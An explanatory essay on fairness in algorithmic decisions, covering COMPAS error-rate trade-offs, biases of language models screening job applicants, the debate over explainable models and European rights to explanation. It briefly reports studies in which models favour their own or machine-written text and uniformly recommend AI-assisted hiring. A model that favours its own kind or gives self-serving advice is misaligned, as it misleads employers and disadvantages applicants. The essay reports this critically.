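FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but had a high-risk rating.
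- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend but had a low-risk rating.

The equation comes from counting correct and false flags. The tool correctly flags p × (1−FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV false ones, so multiplying the two gives the share of the group that is falsely flagged. Dividing that share by 1−p, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

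Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 3,000 people, but 50% of group A and 40% of group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Reoffend, rated high risk (65%) | 975 | 780 |
| Don't reoffend, rated high risk | 650 | 520 |
| Don't reoffend, total | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

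In both groups, 60% of the people rated high risk go on to reoffend, which satisfies Northpointe's measure. But people in group A who do not reoffend are still much more likely to be rated high risk than those in the other group, which was ProPublica's complaint. With these base rates, no adjustment can make PPV, FPR and FNR all equal across the groups unless the tool predicts perfectly or is useless.

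In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova calculated that to equalise the false positive rates while keeping PPV equal, the tool would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Another option is to let PPV differ, for instance by setting a different cutoff for each race, which Chouldechova thought might be preferable in some cases. But with separate cutoffs, a defendant's race would help decide the rating, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on disparate treatment.

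The equation applies to any way of sorting people into high and low risk, including a judge's, so unequal false positive rates don't prove that a tool penalizes people for their race. A tool can also be unfair even if its PPV is equal across groups. The health-care model passed a similar test, because patients of both races with the same score later had about the same costs.

The equation also doesn't show that the gap had to be as large as it was. If the tool in the table had a PPV of 0.9, the false positive rates would fall to about 7% and 5%. The base rates are also uncertain, because they count only recorded reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group, that group's base rate will be too high relative to the other's, and every rate in the equation will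 be wrong. Even with perfect records, someone would have to decide which kind of error matters most, which can't be worked out mathematically.

Reading the COMPAS formula would not have settled the dispute over its fairness, because a tool's error rates depend on the people it scores as well as on its formula. The same formula can have equal error rates across groups in one county and unequal ones in another.

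### Human-like errors in language models

Language models learn from human-written text and reproduce some human cognitive biases. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the attraction effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one more appealing.

In one task, the models had to hire a nurse. Candidate A had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, while candidate B had six and three. The instructions described the two skills as equally important. The researchers then added candidate C, with two years and five. C had less experience than A in both skills but more experience of patient care than B. Nobody should hire C over A, so adding C should not affect the choice between A and B, but it made the models more likely to choose A. The effect appeared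 for all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and for five of six with GPT-4, and it was larger on average with GPT-4.

People in hiring experiments make the same error, so replacing a recruiter with one of these models would not have prevented it. Warning the models about the decoy did not remove the effect. The standard instructions already told the model to be a fair recruiter and judge candidates only on skills and experience, so someone reading those instructions would have seen nothing wrong. Valkanova and Yordanov note that applicants could exploit the effect by submitting a second, slightly worse CV under another name.

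Both models are now old, but newer ones also respond to things that should not matter. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four current open-weight models pairs of résumés in which one was clearly stronger. All four models picked the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first. An employer who feeds in applications alphabetically could disadvantage an ethnic group whose surnames tend to come early in the alphabet, without the model responding to ethnicity.

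The same study found little or no overall bias from the names themselves, whether they were Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes or US surnames associated with different races. Other tests with more realistic hiring prompts have found race and gender effects. Individual scores still varied a lot in the study, and one model gave the same IT résumé 55 under one surname and 78 under another. Such differences went in both directions, so they look more like noise than a consistent bias against a group, but they still disadvantage the applicants who receive the lower scores.

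*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that models in simulated interviews scored confident answers higher than hedged answers with equivalent content. If women or members of some other group hedge more often, this scoring will put them at a disadvantage. Human interviewers may well favor confident answers too.

Language models are also prone to anchoring. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which a high or low starting number shifted models' estimates, and changing the prompt only partly prevented this. It also cites evidence that cognitive biases can differ in size between models and people. An employer therefore can't assume that a model's errors will be the same size as those psychologists have measured in people.

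### A preference for machine-written applications

Many applicants now use language models to write their applications, and employers use language models to read them. This has created a bias with no clear human counterpart, in which models favor writing that resembles their own. Recruiters may have the same preference, but they haven't written a large share of the applications they read.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its contents. They then showed each model the human summary and its own, unlabeled and in random order, and asked it to choose the stronger one.

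The researchers measured bias as the probability that a model chose its own summary minus the probability that it chose the human one. After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, they found gaps of 67 to 82 percentage points for the larger models. GPT-4o had the largest gap, at 82 points, which corresponds to choosing its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

To check whether the machine-written summaries were simply better, the researchers asked 18 people to judge 30 pairs each without knowing who had written which summary. The three models in this check tended to choose their own version even when the judges preferred the human one. This is good evidence that quality doesn't fully explain the models' preference, though the check was small.

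The researchers also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Ten résumés competed for four interviews, and five of the ten had summaries written by the model doing the screening. Depending on the occupation, those five were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview than the résumés with human-written summaries. The advantage could be smaller in real hiring, because in the simulation each résumé with a machine-written summary competed against the same résumé with a human-written one.

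Part of the models' "self-preference" seems to be a preference for machine-written text in general. When they compared their own summaries with those of other models, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 61 and LLaMA-3.3-70B's from 79 to 30. Letting two small models with little self-preference vote alongside GPT-4o reduced its gap to 30.

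Even if every applicant uses a language model, the choice of model can matter. Pagan and colleagues had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, then had nine of those models score the letters. The nine mostly favoured letters from the same models, and all gave below-average scores to letters from two small models that people can run free on a laptop. Letters scored higher when they were easy to read and closely matched the job advertisement, and features like these explained nearly all of the differences in scores between the models that wrote them.

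The effect shrank when the scoring models were also given the candidate's CV. The most favoured writer's advantage fell from 0.45 points on a ten-point scale to 0.12. In the worst pairing, where the stronger candidates used one of the free models and the weaker candidates used DeepSeek V3.2, the mismatch pushed about two of the 25 stronger candidates off the shortlist. This effect is modest, but it adds to the roughly two who lost their places even when everyone used the same writer.

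*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) lists two superficial features, AI-polished prose and layout, among the least stable influences on screening results. Employers also can't rely on a language model's advice about whether to use one in hiring, because in tests for *BiasLab* (2026), models' answers uniformly favored AI-assisted hiring.

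### What models inherit, amplify and add

Several of these faults began with people. Managers made the prejudiced decisions recorded in "was hired" labels, doctors and hospitals gave Black patients less care, and recruiters are swayed by decoys too. Xiao argues that hiring models inherit such biases and amplify them by making privileges such as an elite degree look like neutral signals of merit. This argument is theoretical and not based on measurement, and a particular model may be more or less biased than the people it replaces.

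A model can make an inherited bias worse in two clear ways. The first is through a cutoff, which can turn a lower chance of being hired into no chance at all, as it did for the 150 women in the hiring example. The second is through uniformity across employers. Suppose five employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five reject the applicant is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. If all five use the same model with the same instructions, that chance can be as high as 30%.

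Human recruiters may share stereotypes, so their decisions are not fully independent. But in their résumé experiments, Kline and colleagues found that discrimination varied widely between companies, so a Black applicant rejected by one company because of race might do better at another. Buying models from different developers may not bring back that variation. The nine scoring models that Pagan and colleagues tested ranked candidates very similarly, with an average correlation of about 0.9. Much of that agreement may reflect real differences between the candidates, but it also means that a person underrated by one model can't rely on another to rate them higher.

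The preference for certain AI writing tools is new and hard to see. Employers usually don't know which tool an applicant used, and discrimination law doesn't protect the users of a particular tool as a group. A company could therefore select applicants at equal rates by race and sex while rejecting good candidates because they used a free model to write their cover letters.

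## The case that opaque models hide unfairness and must be explained

Amazon's engineers could neutralise the word "women's" once they had found it, but they could not be sure what else in their models was sorting applicants by sex. An applicant would have had even less to go on. Many lawyers and computer scientists conclude from cases like this that nobody should make serious decisions about people with a model that nobody can explain. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

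1. A model can disadvantage a group through proxies, so the disadvantage may not show up anywhere that people would think to look.
2. Someone who is refused a job or a loan sees only the result. Without a reason, that person can't tell a fair refusal from an unfair one and doesn't know what to contest.
3. An employer, regulator or court that can't find what in a model causes a disadvantage can't repair it.
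4. People who make decisions with serious consequences owe those affected a real chance to discover unfair treatment and have it put right.
5. They should therefore not use a model for such decisions unless they can explain how it reaches them.

The cases in the previous section support the first premise well. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) states the second premise, that people often can't find out why a system reached a decision about them and so have trouble assessing whether it discriminated against them. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that a model may sort people into new classes that don't line up with race, sex or any other protected trait. Most discrimination law doesn't cover such classes, and the people in them may not know that the classes exist.

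The third premise is too strong. The researchers who found and reduced the bias in the health-care model didn't need to understand its calculations. The premise fits Amazon's tool better, because the engineers had to know which terms were acting as proxies before they could address them.

### Explanations added afterwards

An employer who accepts that opaque models must be explained could keep its complex model and add a separate method to explain the results. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this is a mistake, and that builders should use interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high.

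An explanation of this kind is usually a second, simpler model that approximates the first. If it reproduced the original's calculation exactly, nobody would need the original, so it has to differ somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and the people who receive these explanations don't know whether theirs is wrong.

Even where the two models agree, they may agree for different reasons. Suppose a hiring model rejects everyone who has been out of work for more than a year, and that 450 of the 500 women who apply have such a gap, compared with 50 of the 500 men. A second model that rejects all women and accepts all men will match the first in 900 of the 1,000 cases, even though the hiring model has no information about sex. A regulator might still find the second model useful, since it shows who is losing out. But an engineer who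 believed it would look for a sex variable to delete and find none, and a woman who was told she was rejected because of her sex would not learn that the employer was penalising her for the gap. Rudin suggests calling explanations like the second model "summaries of predictions".

Rudin accuses ProPublica of this error in its work on COMPAS. Besides counting false positives, ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores and concluded that they depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. The real calculation does not seem to have the form ProPublica assumed, so COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. This criticism doesn't affect the false positive counts, because ProPublica didn't need a model of COMPAS to produce them.

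As an alternative, Rudin offers a set of rules that a computer found in the same Florida data:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Anyone who reads them can see that a 19-year-old man with a clean record gets a worse prediction than a woman of the same age and record, and can object. Defendants can also check the inputs. If each entry on a 130-item form has an independent 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will have at least one. Rudin adds that COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves,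 but many may not know they need to.

However, a person can read a rule and still not know whether it is fair. The third rule does not show whether police record offences more often in some neighbourhoods than in others. If two groups reoffend at different rates, the three rules are also subject to the same conflict between measures of fairness as COMPAS.

### Whether readable models predict worse

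Rudin calls it a myth that models people can understand are necessarily less accurate. This challenges the usual defence of complex models, that they predict better. Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns measure something meaningful, such as age or number of arrests. On such data, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once someone has prepared the columns carefully.

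Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the prediction methods differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the results, spotting errors and false assumptions in the data, and trying again, and the most accurate models at the end were simple ones.

A simple model of this quality is hard to find, though. The program that produced the three rules, CORELS, searches for the list that minimizes this quantity:

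share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The builder chooses λ (lambda), the penalty for each extra rule. At λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are so many possible lists that checking every one could take impractically long. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

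Rudin proposes that the law forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) discusses a version that puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the model, and predicts that this version would rarely, if ever, allow opaque models for such high-stakes decisions.

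Rudin's accuracy claim has held up fairly well where she made it most firmly. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 that failed to find a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that many interesting real problems are beyond models of this kind. Both the claim and the objection can be right, because a bail file with a few dozen meaningful entries is much easier to summarise in rules than a genome. The claim is also hard to test. As *No silver bullet* points out, nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model, so a defender can always count a successful model as interpretable and a critic can refuse to.

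Hiring is moving away from the tables of measurements Rudin had in mind and toward language models that rate text, such as cover letters or interview transcripts. An employer could have the model first fill in a table, with entries such as years of experience and languages spoken, and then apply a scorecard that applicants can check. The scoring would be readable, but the step from text to table would still be opaque, and a preference for polished machine-written prose could enter there.

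### What decision-makers owe the people they judge

Many people would object to losing a job or a parole hearing to a calculation that nobody could follow, even if the model were fair across groups and more accurate than any readable one. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) try to explain what is wrong with such decisions in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, arguing that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about and that using automated systems sometimes violates those duties.

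In an earlier talk, *What We Owe to Decision Subjects*, Basl, Behrends and Grant (2021) distinguished evidential consideration from moral consideration. A lender might fail to give evidential consideration by overlooking proof that an applicant's missed payments were a bank's mistake. It might fail to give moral consideration by giving no weight to how a refusal would affect the applicant's family.

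On this view, opacity matters because it can stop a decision-maker from doing either properly. A parole board that doesn't know what went into a risk score can't tell whether the score already reflects a prisoner's years of good conduct, so it may count those years twice or not at all. The three philosophers argue that how much transparency a decision-maker owes, and of what kind, depends on the decision, and they do not conclude that every model must be transparent. They treat a breach of duty as a strong reason against an opaque system, but not one that always rules it out.

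This supports the fourth premise whether or not explanations are good at exposing bias, which is a separate and largely empirical question. It also applies more widely than its supporters may want. A recruiter who rejects an application after a minute's glance has hardly considered the applicant either, and if that is acceptable in hiring, a model that weighs every line of the file may be acceptable too.

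*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) describes the purposes that giving reasons serves in law. One is to respect the dignity of the person affected. Another is to respect the decision-maker as a moral agent who needs reasons to act on, which doesn't apply to a model. A third is to make decisions easier to accept. A model's explanations can do this too, but a plausible reason may lead people to accept a biased decision as easily as a sound one.

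### Who gains when a model stays secret

COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin points out that experts designed the tool, and that its documentation suggests people could follow the calculation if they could see it. Publishing it would make little commercial sense, because few courts would pay to license a tool that uses 130 factors if three free rules did as well. The company also loses nothing if a typing error in the form keeps someone in prison.

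Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, analyse this kind of deliberate secrecy. In a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) who has different interests and knows more. Here the public is the principal, and the agents are the agencies, lenders, employers and developers that build and use the models. Secrecy lets the agents hide bias or poor work from the people who are supposed to benefit.

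Agents rarely give that as their reason. They usually say that applicants would game a published model, or that competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg think both worries are sometimes real, but less often than people claim. For disclosure to cause serious gaming, four things have to be true:

- The model relies on imperfect proxies.
- The disclosure concerns something that applicants can change.
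- Changing it costs them little.
- The change raises their score without making them better candidates.

The Amazon model's preference for the verb "executed" meets all four conditions for gaming, since anyone can add a word to a résumé. A preference for applicants who speak Spanish mostly doesn't, because the easiest reliable way to satisfy it is to learn Spanish. A woman who deleted "women's" from the name of her chess club would not be gaming the model either, because Cofone and Strandburg don't count avoiding an *unjustified* penalty as gaming.

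The argument for trade secrecy is similarly limited. Secrecy is justified mainly because it lets inventors recover their costs before rivals copy their work. When a city pays a company to build a custom model, the contract already covers those costs, and when an agency builds its own, taxpayers do. The argument is stronger for an off-the-shelf product sold to many employers, but the owner could still show the model to a regulator without showing it to competitors.

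They propose that the owner first publish how often the model makes each kind of error and how its decisions fall across groups, which is nearly harmless to disclose. A large disparity would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the owner would have to explain it or reveal more. The owner could also disclose the model's objective and the nature of its training data, which applicants cannot manipulate. That information would have exposed the health-care model's use of cost as a label, however complex the model was.

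Employers would find the first step difficult because they don't know how rejected applicants would have performed, so they can publish selection rates by group but not reliable error rates. The analysis is also a legal and economic argument, and doesn't measure how often companies use secrecy to hide bias. But it counters the common excuse that a company can't disclose a label because its model is too complex to understand.

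### Legal rights to a reason

European law partly adopts this position. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect people, and entitles those people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether an explanation even had to be accurate.

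In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When CK asked why, the agency sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, and said that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

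The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data. The agency could not just give her a formula or describe every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It also could not claim that the calculation was too complex to explain. One acceptable method might be to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

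The agency had also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when disclosure would compromise a business secret, but the Court ruled out a blanket exception. A company that claims secrecy must now give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

The phrase "actually applied" matters because a plausible story about the model is not enough. But the suggested method of varying the data is weaker than it looks. Rudin gives the example of a borrower who is told that $1,000 less debt would have secured the loan. This may be true, and the borrower can act on it, but it doesn't show whether the lender would have approved a borrower of another race with the same debt. If the agency told CK that a different address would have changed her score, she might well suspect a proxy.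 What she learns depends on which variations the company chooses to report.

Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, argues more generally that explaining one refusal of benefits may not reveal a bias in the data behind thousands of them. Smith also notes that the GDPR right is narrow, covering only *solely* automated decisions with serious effects. It still applied to the credit agency in CK's case, although the phone operator made the refusal. The EU's AI Act adds its own provisions. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* describes these and the GDPR's provisions as safeguards for both fair outcomes and fair procedures.

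In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons. A reason such as "income too low for the amount requested" lets an applicant check whether the lender has the right income on file. Like the European explanation, it doesn't show whether the lender approved other people with that income.

### Whether an explanation has value of its own

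Even if explanations were always accurate, they might not be worth having. A refused applicant mainly wants to know whether the decision was right, and knowing how a model reached it may not help with that. A perfect explanation of the health-care model would have listed everything that raised or lowered a patient's predicted costs without showing whether cost was a fair basis for offering extra help. On this view, people need a *justification*, meaning good reasons for the decision, whether or not the model used them. An auditor can rely on outcome tests to check for discrimination.

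Other critics say reliability is enough. Buijsman discusses several of them, including Alex London. London points out that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work, and that insisting on explanations could deprive patients of an accurate diagnosis. Maya Krishnan argues that records of outcomes by group are enough to identify bias, and that engineers can correct it without an interpretable model.

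Buijsman answers the critics partly by their own standard, accuracy. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so a more accurate model doesn't guarantee more accurate decisions. In one experiment Buijsman cites, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with advice from a model that was right 86% of the time, because they mostly kept their own answer when the model disagreed. A good explanation might have shown them when to accept the model's advice.

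This part of the reply is still largely unproven. Buijsman concedes that the usual explanation methods, such as listing the features that mattered most, have made little or no difference to how well people use a model's advice. He responds that these methods don't give people real understanding of the model, so the experiments provide little evidence about what understanding would do. In a few studies he points to, explanations designed for the particular task did reduce overreliance and improve results.

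His argument from contestability is stronger. An applicant may accept all the facts in the file and still think the decision-maker drew the wrong conclusion from them. To argue against that conclusion, the applicant needs to know the reasoning behind it, which accuracy figures don't provide. A stated reason that played no part in the decision doesn't help either. If a lender cites a low credit score when the model relied on a postcode, the applicant can spend months correcting the score and then be refused again.

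Buijsman does not want to ban opaque models. He accepts that there is no outcome-based objection to a model that leads to better final decisions despite these difficulties. But he wants someone to be able to explain the *decision*, so he advises against systems that in effect make the decision and leave a person to check it. An employer could follow this advice by having a model identify qualifications that a recruiter has missed, while the recruiter decides and gives the reasons. The applicant could then contest those reasons, provided they were the recruiter's real ones.

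## The case that models are easier to examine than people

A recruiter's stated reasons are useful to a rejected applicant only if they are the real reasons, and Kleinberg and colleagues think that even an honest recruiter may be unable to give them. A manager might say that the people hired seemed like "good workers", which could mean almost anything. In an eye-tracking study that Kleinberg and colleagues cite, hiring managers looked at each résumé for an average of six seconds and spent 80% of that time on six items, such as the current job title. How the managers weighed those items is still largely unknown.

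The four researchers accept that reading a model's code won't show what it will do, but they argue that investigators can still prove discrimination. When a company hires fewer women than men, a court needs to know what caused the gap. An investigator can examine the data used to build the model, the outcome it was built to predict, and how it responds to new files. A recruiter also learned from past cases and has an outcome in mind, but an investigator can't inspect either.

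Being able to test a single case matters because US courts do not always accept statistics as proof of discrimination. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer cited evidence that death sentences were more common when the offender was Black and the victim white. The Supreme Court rejected his challenge because he had not proved discrimination in his own case. Nobody could repeat his sentencing with a white defendant, but an investigator can rerun a model on one applicant's file and change only the race.

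### Tracing a hiring gap to its source

Suppose a company uses a model to choose salespeople, and men score an average of 12 points higher than women on a 100-point scale. Kleinberg and colleagues would have an investigator check the screening rule, the chosen outcome, the inputs and the training. Any part of the gap that these don't explain comes from differences that exist outside the decision.

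The investigator first changes the applicant's sex in some files and runs them through the screening rule. The scores stay the same because the company deleted sex from its data. The training program produced the rule mechanically from what the builders gave it, so the investigator next examines the builders' choices.

The model's developers chose first-year sales as the outcome to predict. The company had been giving women smaller accounts, so their sales understate their ability. An investigator can retrain the model on another outcome in the company's records, such as sales relative to account size, and see how far the gap between men and women narrows. If the company insists that it values first-year sales most, the investigator can check that claim against years of performance reviews and promotions.

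The inputs are also a problem, because the company recorded full-time sales experience but not part-time experience, which was more common among the women. An investigator can compare the company's inputs with what similar companies collect, or gather the missing information and retrain the model.

The last problem is in the training data. An earlier manager felt threatened by capable women and hired only women who interviewed badly. The women in the data therefore sold less than other women with the same files would have, so the model scores women too low. An investigator might find this by comparing the women in the data with all the women who applied, but not if nobody recorded the interviews. Careless or dishonest training is easier to catch. A third party can repeat the training from the same data and see whether the new model predicts much better. They can also run the same training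 procedure on invented data in which women sell more than men. If the model still ranks men higher, something is wrong with the procedure.

Kleinberg and colleagues write this breakdown as an equation. In slightly simplified notation:

D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

D is the men's average minus the women's average of the quantity in parentheses. The letter f stands for an applicant's true value to the company, g for the outcome the builders chose to predict, h for the best possible prediction of that outcome from the inputs they collected, and t for the trained model's score.

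| Quantity | Gap between men and women | Added at this step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value (f) | 2 | 2 | Outside the decision: fewer women had earlier chances to work in sales |
| First-year sales (g) | 7 | 5 | Choice of outcome |
| Best prediction from the inputs (h) | 10 | 3 | Choice of inputs |
| Model's score (t) | 12 | 2 | Training |

The terms on the right cancel to leave D(t), so the equation holds for every model. Filling in the numbers is much harder, because nobody knows the true value of the applicants the company rejected. An investigator can measure how the gap changes from one recorded outcome to another, but not the 2 points in the first row. The equation describes average scores, while the gap in hiring rates also depends on the company's cutoff.

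An employer is also not always free to act on the part of the gap that comes from outside. US law forbids favouring men because customers prefer to buy from them, and Kleinberg and colleagues think a model can break this rule even without the applicants' sex as an input.

Retraining a model can also give surprising results. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated college admissions with data on 4,274 white and 469 Black students. In each simulated class, 14% of the admitted students would go on to get low grades. The class was 7% Black when the model did not use race and 19% Black when it did, because school records predicted college grades differently for Black and white students. The Black sample is small, and US courts might not let a college use the second model. But an auditor could still train one to learn how leaving race out had changed who was admitted.

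### How many decisions it takes to see a gap

Suppose a recruiter invites 35% of men and 30% of women to interview. A standard approximation gives the number of decisions an investigator needs in each group to detect a gap like this:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the average of the two rates, 0.325, and δ (delta) is the gap, 0.05. The answer is 16 × 0.219 / 0.0025, or about 1,400 men and 1,400 women.

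The 16 comes from the usual standards for a statistical test. An observed rate varies by chance with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The difference between two such rates has twice that variance, so its standard error is √(2p(1 − p)/n). To have an 80% chance of finding a gap that is significant at the 5% level, the investigator needs a gap of about 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ to that value and solving for n gives 15.7 × p(1 − p)/δ², and statisticians round 15.7 up to 16. Because δ is squared, a gap half as wide takes about four times as many cases.

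A recruiter who handles 500 applications a year would need more than five years to make 2,800 decisions. Even then, the men and women who applied would differ in their qualifications, so a gap in their outcomes might not be due to sex. The investigator also cannot give the recruiter the same files again with the names changed, because the recruiter might remember the files or guess the purpose.

In a day, an investigator can run a model twice on the same 1,400 files, listing each person first as a man and then as a woman, with identical qualifications. If the model is a fixed formula, one changed decision proves that it uses sex, and the other runs show how often sex changes the decision. If the model is a language model whose answers vary, the investigator needs to run each version of a file several times to separate the effect of sex from random variation.

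Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the four researchers, has examined both human and algorithmic decision-makers. In a 2019 newspaper column carried by Deccan Herald, he compared his résumé experiment with Bertrand to his later work on the health-care model. In the résumé experiment, the researchers spent months collecting job advertisements every day, faxing out invented résumés, setting up phone numbers with voicemail and waiting for employers to call before they had any data to analyse. In the health-care study, researchers could in effect test what the model would do with a patient hundreds of thousands of times.

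The speed of testing helps only if the investigator changes the right input. Changing only the applicant's stated sex will not reveal a penalty for mentioning a women's organisation. The investigator would also have to think of removing that mention.

### What a model revealed about New York's bail judges

Investigators can also use models to find errors in people's decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared New York City's bail judges with a model, using the records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. New York law required the judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained the model to predict missed court dates. It used age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The model was itself opaque, since it added up many small decision trees, each fitted to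 the errors of the ones before it.

The judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those they released missed a court date. This alone doesn't prove that the judges made a mistake, because they might have known the risk and thought it didn't justify jail.

The study compared strict judges with lenient ones who heard similar cases. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more. If this second group had chosen its extra detainees by risk, all of them could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. If these judges had followed the model's ranking, they could have prevented as many missed court dates by jailing 2.8 percentage points more defendants instead of 6.6.

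This comparison is fairly secure because it involves jailing only people whom lenient judges had released, and records show how they behaved. The study's best-known estimate also involves releasing people whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows whether they would have returned to court. The researchers assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If so, jailing people strictly in order of predicted risk would cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4%, a 42% reduction, without any more missed court dates.

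Judges see things that the records leave out, so the assumption could be wrong. In the researchers' example, judges jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo, so the young defendants they release are safer than those they jail, even when their records look the same. To see how much this could matter, the researchers supposed that everyone even the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to miss court. The model then kept 44% of its gain, which still means about 19% fewer people in jail. However, both figures come from simulations in which judges follow every recommendation.

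In the New York analysis, the researchers use "crime" as shorthand for a missed court date, so the often-reported 42% fall in jailing with "no increase in crime" means no increase in missed court dates. They checked rearrests separately and found that ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would have reduced rearrests by 11% with the same number of people in jail.

The model's advantage did not depend on jailing more people from minority groups. If the model had jailed the same number of people as the judges, Black and Hispanic defendants would have made up 90.1% of those jailed, compared with 88.9% under the judges. When the researchers capped the number jailed from each group at the judges' figure, the model kept almost all of its advantage.

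A second model was then trained to predict the judges' decisions, without data on how any defendant behaved afterwards. It used only the written record, while the judges also saw the defendant in court. If seeing the defendant had helped, the judges should have done better than the model, but they did worse. The second-most-lenient fifth of judges could have prevented as many missed court dates by following the model and jailing 4.7 percentage points more people instead of 6.6. Models of individual judges also did better than the judges themselves, so averaging many opinions doesn't fully explain the result. The judges' responses to what they saw in court seem to have added mostly noise to their decisions.

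### Finding what sways a judge

Judges see defendants' faces in court. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a model to predict detention from mug shots alone. It accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in detention. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of detention 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points. Age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial traits that psychologists had already studied explained little of the model's ability to predict detention.

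The researchers now had a model that could predict judges' decisions from defendants' faces, but they didn't know which features it was using. Such a model can have tens of millions of adjustable numbers, and each pixel means little by itself. They therefore used a computer to alter artificial mug shots to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention while otherwise changing the face as little as possible. Paid participants saw pairs of these images, guessed which face the model rated more likely to be jailed, and learned whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from a little above chance to nearly 70%, and they then described the difference in words.

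Many participants said that one face looked better groomed. Other people rated real mug shots for grooming, and their ratings matched the model's predictions to some extent. The researchers repeated the procedure with grooming held constant, and participants noticed that some faces were wider or puffier. Judges jailed the least groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points more often than the best groomed quarter, and the least heavy-faced quarter 7 points more often than the most heavy-faced. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society were not familiar with either pattern.

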